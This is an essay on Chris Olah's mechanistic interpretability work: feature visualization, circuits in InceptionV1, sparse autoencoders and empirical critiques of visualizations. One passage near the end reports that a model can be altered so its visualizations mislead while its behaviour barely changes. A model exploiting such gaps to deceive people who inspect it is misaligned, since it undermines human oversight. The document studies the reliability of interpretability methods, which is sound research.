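# Looking at neurons first: Chris Olah's visual approach to interpretability

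## Why Olah argues for looking at neurons before theorizing

Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works on interpretability, the attempt to explain how an artificial neural network arrives at its outputs. He helped start mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the explanation in the network's internal parts. Olah and his collaborators usually begin with one part, make a picture of what it responds to, and trace its connections to other parts before proposing a general account. Much of this work appeared in Distill, an online journal he helped found, and most of the early work was on a single image classifier, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which Google researchers trained on the ImageNet photographs.

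### Neurons, weights and the missing program

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step many times. A neuron, or unit, receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The output *a* is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to a given input. Activity in an earlier neuron excites this one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs a score for each category the network can assign. In InceptionV1, the same detector runs at every position in the image, and "neuron"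 usually means the whole channel of these identical detectors.

Nobody chooses the network's weights. Training starts them at random values and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce errors on labelled photographs. The result is a file of several million numbers. An engineer can inspect each number and rerun the calculation exactly, but the file has no variable names or comments, and no part of it is labelled "dog". In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that people cannot write a program that classifies images, yet they can set up a network whose training produces one. He added that if an alien organism landed and could do such things, biologists would fight for the right to study it.

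### From DeepDream to Anthropic

The practice grew out of DeepDream, code released in 2015 by a group at Google that included Olah and Alexander Mordvintsev. It altered images to strengthen whatever a network already responded to in them, and the psychedelic results became a small art movement. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe how *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill in 2017, used the same techniques on individual neurons and found detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. That article left open how the neurons affected the network's decisions, so the 2018 paper, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the pictures with estimates of the neurons' influence. A reader could then see a floppy-ear detector respond to a photograph and raise the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

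Olah then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, which began the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles on the weights between neurons, with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020). He left at the end of that year to help found Anthropic, where the work moved to language models. Dario Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a few neurons in these models made sense immediately, but the vast majority looked like jumbles of unrelated words and concepts. The team turned to combinations of neurons, still inspecting them before building a theory, and found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model.

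### The microscope and the missing paradigm

*Zoom In* bases its argument on an episode in the history of biology. Microscopes existed for around fifty years without much scientific use, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Cell biology then became possible. It studied different objects from zoology, so it was a new kind of inquiry rather than a more careful version of the old one. *Zoom In* suggests that visualizations of neurons might do something similar, if more modest, for deep learning. Most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights.

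Olah's team found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, which is a useful cue for the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team had not predicted these neurons, though they seem obvious in hindsight. A researcher who theorized first, by listing plausible detectors and testing for each, would probably have missed them.

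The second part of the argument comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn distinguished periods when a scientific community shares a paradigm, meaning an agreed set of objects, methods and standards, from periods when it has none. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, pointed out to Olah's team that interpretability closely resembled a field without a paradigm. Its researchers did not agree on what to study or on how to tell a good result from a bad one. Some, from deep learning, wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods. Others, from human-computer interaction, wanted experiments with users. Both standards measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, taken from natural science. They would treat the network as a biologist treats an organism, making empirical claims about it and asking whether those claims are true. This differs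 from testing usefulness because an explanation can satisfy its users while misdescribing the network.

Olah and Jermyn develop the point about Kuhn in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), where they argue that interpretability is in the position of physics in the 1800s. A physicist today can test general relativity against a specific rival by looking for a measurement on which the two disagree, because the field has already narrowed the candidates. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, so no experiment for choosing among the listed answers could have found the right one. Olah had made a similar point about AI safety in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that trying to theorize about it a priori "can really easily lead you astray".

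### What a summary number leaves out

A single score is a poor guide to the right hypotheses when researchers don't yet know them. Olah and Jermyn illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of eleven points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In every one, the horizontal values average 9, the vertical values average 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. Anyone who saw only these statistics would think the four datasets were the same, but their plots look very different. One is a loose cloud around a line, and another is a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, and one outlier tilts the fit. In the last, ten points share the same horizontal value, and one distant point creates the whole correlation.

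Olah and Jermyn therefore complain that papers in the field often define a metric that supposedly corresponds to some interesting property, then measure it with great care, including error bars, when the correspondence itself is the doubtful step. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for research that has the outward form of rigour. They also include an example of their own.

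It concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. To keep most features silent, the usual recipe adds a penalty proportional to the size of each feature's activation (an L1 penalty). That penalty pulls on strong activations as hard as on weak ones, so the features come out weaker than they should. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to cure this with a different penalty on an activation *x*:

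(*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*)

The slope of this curve is *A* when *x* is zero and falls towards zero as *x* grows. The penalty therefore pushes weakly active features towards zero and has little effect on strongly active ones. For a given number of active features, the autoencoder preserved more of the model's performance, often much more, so the penalty worked by the two standard measures. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced this to features that were active far too often, the worst of them on more than 10 per cent of the data. Varying both constants and adjusting the architecture did not fix the problem, so they set the idea aside.

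The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a tanh penalty again, this time with a learned threshold below which a feature's activation counts as zero. The episode therefore shows a problem with the two metrics, neither of which captured the property the researchers cared about most, rather than with the tanh penalty itself. It is also weaker evidence for looking over counting than it first appears, since inspection revealed that something was wrong, but a count of how often features fired revealed what. Olah and Jermyn would not object, because they want qualitative results to guide the choice of metrics, not replace them.

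### Who praises the approach

The fullest praise comes from people close to Olah. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes Olah's hope for a machine-learning field that puts understanding ahead of benchmark records, with a large share of its members gathering information about what models do. He calls this vision "very aligned with traditional scientific virtues". Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, warned that it was his own interpretation, and later joined Anthropic. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt "a truly systematic research program" for understanding how models work internally. In the same essay, he mentions the company's plan to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Neel Nanda, who used to work on Olah's team and is now at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025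 that the field "is trying to be the biology of AI".

Writers outside that circle have also compared the field to biology, though often to describe the research rather than to judge it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens building language models to gardening, quotes Martin Wattenberg of Harvard asking how on earth a tomato plant works, and traces the inspiration for mechanistic interpretability to neuroscience. Wattenberg has some connection to Olah's work, since *Zoom In* thanks him for comments. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on researchers who study language models as biologists might study unfamiliar organisms, and the technology site TechSpot relayed the report. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, a neuroscientist's introduction to the field, goes further, though it praises the methods more than Olah. It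 argues that the field's techniques could extract scientific facts from trained models, especially facts about biological brains.

Assessments from the philosophy of science are more mixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, credit *Zoom In* with founding the field and moving towards explanations that are faithful to the model and open to refutation. They also worry that naturalism may stop short of the laws a science eventually needs. They suggest that a researcher who counts and names every feature in a model may resemble a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem and learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the related argument that the field should examine the concepts and assumptions it brings to the models as well as the models themselves.

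They are closer to Olah's view than the beetle comparison suggests. Olah and colleagues expect recurring patterns of connection to matter more in the long run than any individual circuit, but they think researchers will study those patterns better after understanding a number of particular cases. The two sides disagree about when to start generalizing, and nobody has a principled way to settle that.

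### What the microscope did not show

The history of the cell, as told in *Zoom In*, also shows the limits of observation. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form freely in the way crystals do, was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong", because new cells come from the division of old ones. Schwann had studied cells through a microscope and was still wrong about their origin. Olah and colleagues cite the error to defend bold conjecture, and offer three speculative claims of their own in the same spirit. But the error is equally good evidence that a conjecture needs some test besides the observations that prompted it.

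The most famous puzzling neuron in InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* explained such neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, misread this evidence, though he calls the new essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, careful observers looked at a real neuron and drew the wrong theory from it, and that theory then led much of the field to stop studying neurons directly.

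Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, turned this kind of worry into a general objection in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They named Olah's Distill articles among the many studies that build intuition through rich images. They argued that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. Researchers can read what they already believe into the picture, as in a Rorschach test, and they are tempted to pick the examples that look best. The paper's most damaging evidence concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many such methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. The maps looked sensible because they traced edges,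 which people find meaningful anyway.

Leavitt and Morcos's case against single neurons is weaker against Olah, because it draws on experiments about class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron's response differs between categories such as "beagle" and "teapot". When they trained networks under a penalty that discouraged class selectivity, performance held up and sometimes improved. But a neuron that detects curves responds to beagles and teapots alike, so it could have low class selectivity and still be the curve detector Olah takes it to be. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for stronger hypotheses does apply to his work. Showing that curve-detecting neurons exist is a weak result. A strong hypothesis would predict that silencing them harms the recognition of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and a test of it would compare that harm with the effect of silencing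 a combination of neurons.

*Zoom In*, published seven months earlier, had already offered an answer. Anyone who understands a circuit, a small set of features and the weights between them, should be able to predict what will change when an experimenter edits those weights. Suppose a neuron detects cars from windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. Flipping its incoming weights upside down should then produce a detector for overturned cars. If the neuron still prefers upright ones, that explanation is false. The test doesn't depend on anyone finding a picture persuasive. Olah and colleagues admit that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole network. The essay also promises more of these tests than it reports. It describes a hand-built copy of the curve detectors that closely mimics the originals, but leaves the weight-editing test of its dog-head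 circuit to a future article.

The answer meets the objection in principle, but practice has not fully caught up. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than the visual methods that pair criticized, and they rate its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. But they also find that many current interpretations fall short of the standard. Intervening on a feature often disturbs several behaviours at once, or works on one input but fails on a similar one. Sometimes several features appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the cause.

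## How a picture of a neuron is made and what it tells a viewer

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can search a dataset for the images that activate it most strongly, or have a computer construct such an image from scratch. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert worked out what became the standard method for constructing these images.

### Climbing the gradient

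The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The image starts as random noise. For every colour value of every pixel, the computer calculates how much the neuron's activation would rise if that value went up slightly. The full list of these numbers is the gradient. The computer moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of such methods, write one step as

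*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε* · ∂*a*(*x*ₜ)/∂*x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *a*(*x*ₜ) is the neuron's activation and *ε* is the size of the step.

The researcher has to decide what *a* measures. It can be the activation at a single position or of a whole channel, and most of the 2017 pictures used a whole channel. For an output category such as "beagle", the article recommends maximizing the network's raw score rather than the probability derived from it, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to reduce the evidence for every other category, which produces a picture that shows little about beagles.

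### Why the first result is noise

Without further constraints, these steps produce an image that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a classifier labels "bell pepper", though a person sees only fine-grained noise. Such noise is called high-frequency because the values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. As the gradient passes back through these layers, some pixels receive larger values than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. "Feature Visualization" (2017) leaves the effect partly unexplained, but suggests that it is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

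Researchers therefore add constraints. A frequency penalty *R* changes the goal from maximizing *a*(*x*) to maximizing *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *R* might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also weaken the sharp edges that real objects have.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel then no longer activates the neuron, but an eye can still activate it after moving a few pixels.

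A learned prior is a much stronger constraint. The researcher trains a second network to generate realistic images from short codes, then searches among the codes instead of the pixels. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

The article's main technical contribution was a change of coordinates, the decorrelated Fourier parameterization. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. In photographs the broad waves carry most of the energy, and the red, green and blue values at a point tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescaled the waves to equal energy, mixed the colours into combinations that vary independently, and took their gradient steps in the new coordinates. The possible images and the peaks of activation stay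 the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so fine patterns grow more slowly and the search can end on a different peak. The new coordinates produced better pictures in fewer steps. The researchers could not say for certain whether the change only sped up the search or also steered it, though it seemed to reduce noise even with every other constraint switched off.

*Feature Visualization* combines this parameterization with random transformations for most of its pictures. Each of these pictures took 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

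### From dog heads to fur

A clear picture can still mislead a viewer about what a neuron detects. The optimized image for unit 143 of mixed4a, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, shows eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Anyone who saw only that image would probably call the unit a dog-head detector.

To check, the authors optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing. They first needed a measure of likeness that ignores where things are. For each image they computed a table *G*, the Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer:

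*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) · *a*ⱼ(*x*, *y*)

Each table entry is a sum over all positions (*x*, *y*), so it is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. Maximizing it together with the activation favors images that differ from one another but still activate the neuron.

Some of the new images made for unit 143 with the diversity term had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat. Both the photographs and the diversity term contributed to the correction for unit 143. The same technique produced several kinds of ball for another unit, and cats, foxes and cars for a third, which is a polysemantic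 neuron. However, the diversity term can add unrelated things to an image, including eyes, and there is no natural point at which a set of images is diverse enough.

### Where human judgment enters

People make two judgments here. The researcher picks constraints, usually by seeing which settings give a convincing picture, and the viewer then names what the picture shows. Leavitt and Morcos's comparison with a Rorschach test was about the viewer's judgment, but the researcher's is harder to see in a finished article.

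Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) are unusually open about such choices in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They visualized features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating model. They tried several values of each setting and kept the one that looked best. One setting had no consistent effect, so they ran both versions for every feature and reported the better picture. One feature at first produced a muddy texture, something like a crowd. Under stronger random transformations it produced cables, which also appear in the feature's dataset examples, and the researchers concluded that the constraints had helped the search escape an uninterpretable peak. They may be right, but the muddy texture also came from maximizing the feature, and they set it aside largely because it made no sense to a human viewer.

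Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that adversarial examples suggest networks may rely on patterns people cannot perceive. If so, a constraint that removes whatever looks like noise could also remove part of what the neuron detects. The 2017 article argues that such patterns do not occur in real life, so they matter little to how the network treats photographs. That argument is reasonable for the checkerboards, which have a known mechanical source, but weaker for everything else the constraints suppress.

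### What viewers can predict

Borowski and colleagues also ran the first experiments on whether the pictures help people predict the activations of neurons inside a network. A participant saw reference images for one InceptionV1 neuron and then had to say which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and participants without reference images scored close to that. In the first experiment, ten participants averaged 82 per cent with optimized images as references and 92 per cent with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster.

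A second experiment, with 23 participants, included a condition with a single strongly activating reference image. Accuracy was 65 per cent with an optimized image and 73 per cent with a photograph. People who knew such networks well did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, choosing neurons with especially clear pictures made no significant difference either.

The optimized images were informative, but less so than a handful of photographs. The task may have favoured photographs, though. A participant can match one photograph to another by its general subject or colours without knowing which part of it the neuron responds to, and optimized images are meant to isolate that part.

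After reviewers and audiences raised the question of causes, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) built a task around it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two versions, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. In one version the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. The viewer had to choose the version that activated the neuron more. The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and its two first authors also did the task as experts.

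| References shown to the viewer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 68 per cent |
| Photographs, photographs blurred outside the key patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66 to 67 per cent |
| None | 60 per cent |

The paper's results section gives the first figure as 67 per cent, but with either figure, scores did not differ significantly between the kinds of reference. Only the viewers without references did significantly worse. Simple rules of thumb, such as choosing the version that leaves the main object uncovered, scored 63 per cent without any references. Experts beat crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Viewers agreed with one another only moderately, and those who saw optimized images were relatively inconsistent, as one would expect if different people read different things into them.

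The researchers acknowledge that a square of fixed size is imprecise. It may cover more than the relevant feature or miss part of it. Accuracy also varied greatly between neurons. Even so, the experiment directly tested the advantage that the 2017 article had claimed for optimized images, and the advantage did not appear.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the earlier two-photograph test on nine models. Optimized images helped less than photographs on all of them. For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. Seeing a picture of what activates a neuron most seems to give a viewer little help in recognizing inputs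 that activate it a bit less.

### How the network processes an optimized image

These studies all measure people, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured the network in *Don't trust your eyes*. They optimized images for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit has a known category, then fed the images back through the network and recorded the activations in every earlier layer. If the optimized "cat" image explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in those layers as a photograph of a cat. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

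The optimized images scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that they activated those layers no more like cat photographs than like photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. It would be harmless if the images differed only in low-level details, but the low scores extend into layers where the 2017 article found detectors for parts of objects. The check covered only last-layer units, and most of the pictures in Olah's work show neurons in earlier layers, so the result casts doubt on those pictures but does not test them.

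The paper also considers what such pictures could guarantee in principle. A viewer who knows the inputs that activate a neuron least and most, and the activation at both, still can't always predict the activation for other inputs. For example, the functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x*²⁰ both increase throughout the interval from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. A perfect visualization of *f* would therefore be identical to one of *g*. Yet at *x* = 0.9, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives about 0.12, so one is close to its maximum and the other is close to its minimum.

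The theorem extends this to several broad classes of function, including the functions that neural networks compute. A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range, and the theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function the viewer is looking at, the same class contains another function with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

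This is a statement about worst cases, and trained neurons may not be among them. It also assumes that the viewer has only the two extremes, but diverse images and dataset examples give more information. Still, the fall to near chance in the harder 2023 test suggests that the difficulty also arises in practice. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network and form hypotheses, and using other methods to confirm those hypotheses.

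### Methods and tests since 2025

The experiments with viewers and the similarity check all used the 2017 recipe or a close adaptation of it, and newer methods produce clearer images. Instead of maximizing a neuron's activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations across the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images, such as the photographs that most activate the neuron. For neurons inside the network, it weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, so that grass behind an animal does not appear in the picture of a beak detector.

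The VITAL paper tested its images on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For the output categories of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, CLIP's top prediction was correct for 67 per cent of VITAL's images, 7 per cent of those made with the 2017 method and 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of VITAL's images also came much closer to the true category. But the method copies statistics from real photographs, so its images were almost certain to resemble them. In the study's three main tasks, people rated or described images but did not have to predict a neuron's response.

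Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice between natural-looking and faithful images as a trade-off with an explicit formula. They draw images from the distribution

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*β* · *s*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* as a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation and *β* sets how much the activation counts. At *β* = 0 the formula gives ordinary images, and larger values favour stronger activation. The formula also avoids a weakness of dataset search, where a cut-off tends to select images that only just pass it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model. Their *p* comes from a diffusion model, however, so the old problem with learned priors returns: some of what the viewer sees may come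 from the image generator.

Another way to test feature visualization is to use it where the answer is already known. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied it to a model that predicts human brain activity. They used the same settings for every brain region and avoided learned priors, which might have introduced faces themselves. For the primary visual cortex, which responds to edges, they got small oriented edges. For the fusiform face area, they got eyes, noses and jaws. For a region that responds to places, they got only parallel lines, which they declined to interpret as scenes.

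This is encouraging, but the test could have been stronger. The researchers knew what each region should show when they judged the images, and they replaced one face panel in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced, as the caption discloses. The optimized face also raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. An image can therefore show the right kind of thing and still be very different from the images the brain or the model normally processes.

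### Causes, companions and variable names

One of three replies from defenders of the 2017 method is that optimized images separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible, whereas optimization doesn't favor including a branch that has no effect on the neuron. For one feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study, the dataset examples have no object or texture in common, but the optimized images consistently show strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. These strokes help a viewer see that the photographs share a diagonal composition. The 2021 occlusion test found no such advantage on average, so the benefit probably depends on the feature.

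The second reply is that nobody was supposed to use the pictures alone. *Feature Visualization* checks its reading of unit 143 against photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same practice. This reply is a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against that of weak evidence, because viewers in the occlusion test who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw only one kind.

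Olah made the third reply to a sceptical audience in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), a few months before Geirhos and colleagues first released their paper. He said that the visualizations "are just variable names" and that the weights are the program's code. A suggestive picture is a better name than a label such as "4C447", which is meaningless to a reader. He thought the picture provided "certain kinds of causal evidence" of what a neuron does, but he did not regard it as decisive, and he said that anyone who wanted to be confident would need to investigate in much more detail.

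This requires much less of the pictures than the 2017 article did when it offered them as a way to understand what a model is really looking for. But a wrong name would still cause mistakes. In Olah's example, weights connect a car detector to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. A researcher who had misnamed the window detector would also misread its connection to the car detector.

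## From single neurons to circuits: the work of 2018 and 2020

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used pictures of neurons to explain how a network classified a single photograph. The Circuits thread, from 2020, moved on to the weights, which stay the same for every photograph.

### Pictures, influence and groups

A layer's activations for one photograph form a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. Olah and Satyanarayan paired each activation with its neuron's feature visualization and sorted the pairs by activation size. They called this a semantic dictionary. At a position on a Labrador's head, the top entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur instead of three index numbers.

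Olah and his co-authors preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness, and a single label would hide these differences. A network may also detect things that people recognise but have no word for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A strongly active neuron can still have little influence on the output. To estimate influence, Olah and Satyanarayan used a simple form of attribution, which multiplies a neuron's activation *a* by the rate at which the output *y* rises with it:

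attribution = *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

Suppose a photograph of a Labrador with a tennis ball gives a floppy-ear neuron an activation of 4 and a ball neuron an activation of 10. The "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each added unit of floppy-ear activation and by 0.1 for each added unit of ball activation. The attributions are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the floppy-ear neuron contributes twice as much to the score even though its activation is lower.

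In the interface, a reader could start from a main contributor such as the floppy-ear detector, see where in the photograph it responded, and click through to the earlier neurons that contributed to it.

That was still too much to read. A layer has hundreds of channels, and tens of thousands of neurons if each position counts separately. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore arranged the activations for one photograph in a table *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two much smaller tables:

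*A* ≈ *WH*

In this matrix factorization, each row of *H* describes a group of channels that tend to be active together, and *W* gives the strength of each group at each position. The tables contain only positive numbers and zeros, because the groups then seemed more independent and more meaningful. The groups fit only the photograph they came from. Any grouping loses information, but the researcher can choose what to preserve by factorizing either the activations, which show what the network detected, or the attributions, which show what led to the result.

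### Two doubts about the interface

Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledged two weaknesses in their approach. A semantic dictionary assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing in every photograph. This seemed true of many neurons in InceptionV1, but others were polysemantic. Olah and Satyanarayan had also chosen this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not yet know why.

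They also doubted whether attribution makes sense at all when neurons interact. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The formula gives each neuron an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, twice the actual score of 6. Switching the neurons on one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the first has no effect while the other is at zero, so whichever comes second is assigned the full 6. Olah and Satyanarayan called this problem path dependence. They believed, from experience with the interface rather than a test, that it did not dominate their results.

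They were more confident about neighbouring layers. Before the step that sets negative totals to zero, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, so each input contributes exactly its activation times its weight. The Circuits thread focused on these direct connections.

### Three claims and 10,000 neurons

Distill announced the thread as an attempt to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which seemed few enough for a group effort. The journal invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, along with critical comments from experts in adjacent fields, and labelled all of it early exploratory research. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk from the same year, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well.

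The three speculative claims in *Zoom In* are:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand just as they can features.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

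Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue even if universality proved false, but researchers would then have to focus on a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

### How weights become readable

The weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 best illustrate the claim about circuits. The model has small curve detectors in a layer called mixed3a and more sophisticated ones in the next layer, mixed3b. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. Someone who didn't know what the two neurons detect would see only a grid of positive and negative numbers.

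Once we know what both neurons detect, the grid of weights between them is easy to interpret. Between detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are close to zero or slightly negative. So the later neuron becomes more active when the early detector responds to a short piece of curve with the right tangent anywhere along that arc. If the early detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the later detector has a different orientation, the whole pattern rotates to match.

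This reading is somewhat simplified. The network first squeezes the channels through a narrow intermediate step, so it does not store these 25 numbers. Olah and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the two sets of weights together, ignoring one point where the network sets negative values to zero. They also left out many smaller connections.

A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. The network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron combines them and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In his talk, Olah reported that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals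 facing right. That result supports the account of one part of the circuit, but it doesn't test the mutual inhibition or how the pathways combine.

### Seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the thread's most thorough study, examines ten neurons in mixed3b and separates several things that "this neuron detects curves" can mean. The neuron might respond to curves themselves or to something that usually accompanies them. It might respond to all kinds of curves or only to some. It might also have a second, unrelated function. The ten neurons might or might not detect the same shape at different angles. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments, which bear on these questions in different ways.

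The first evidence comes from feature visualization. Optimizing images to activate the neurons produced curves every time, even with a term that encouraged diverse images. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond to something found near curves rather than to the curves themselves, or that they have a second preference of similar strength. But the images show only what activates the neurons most strongly.

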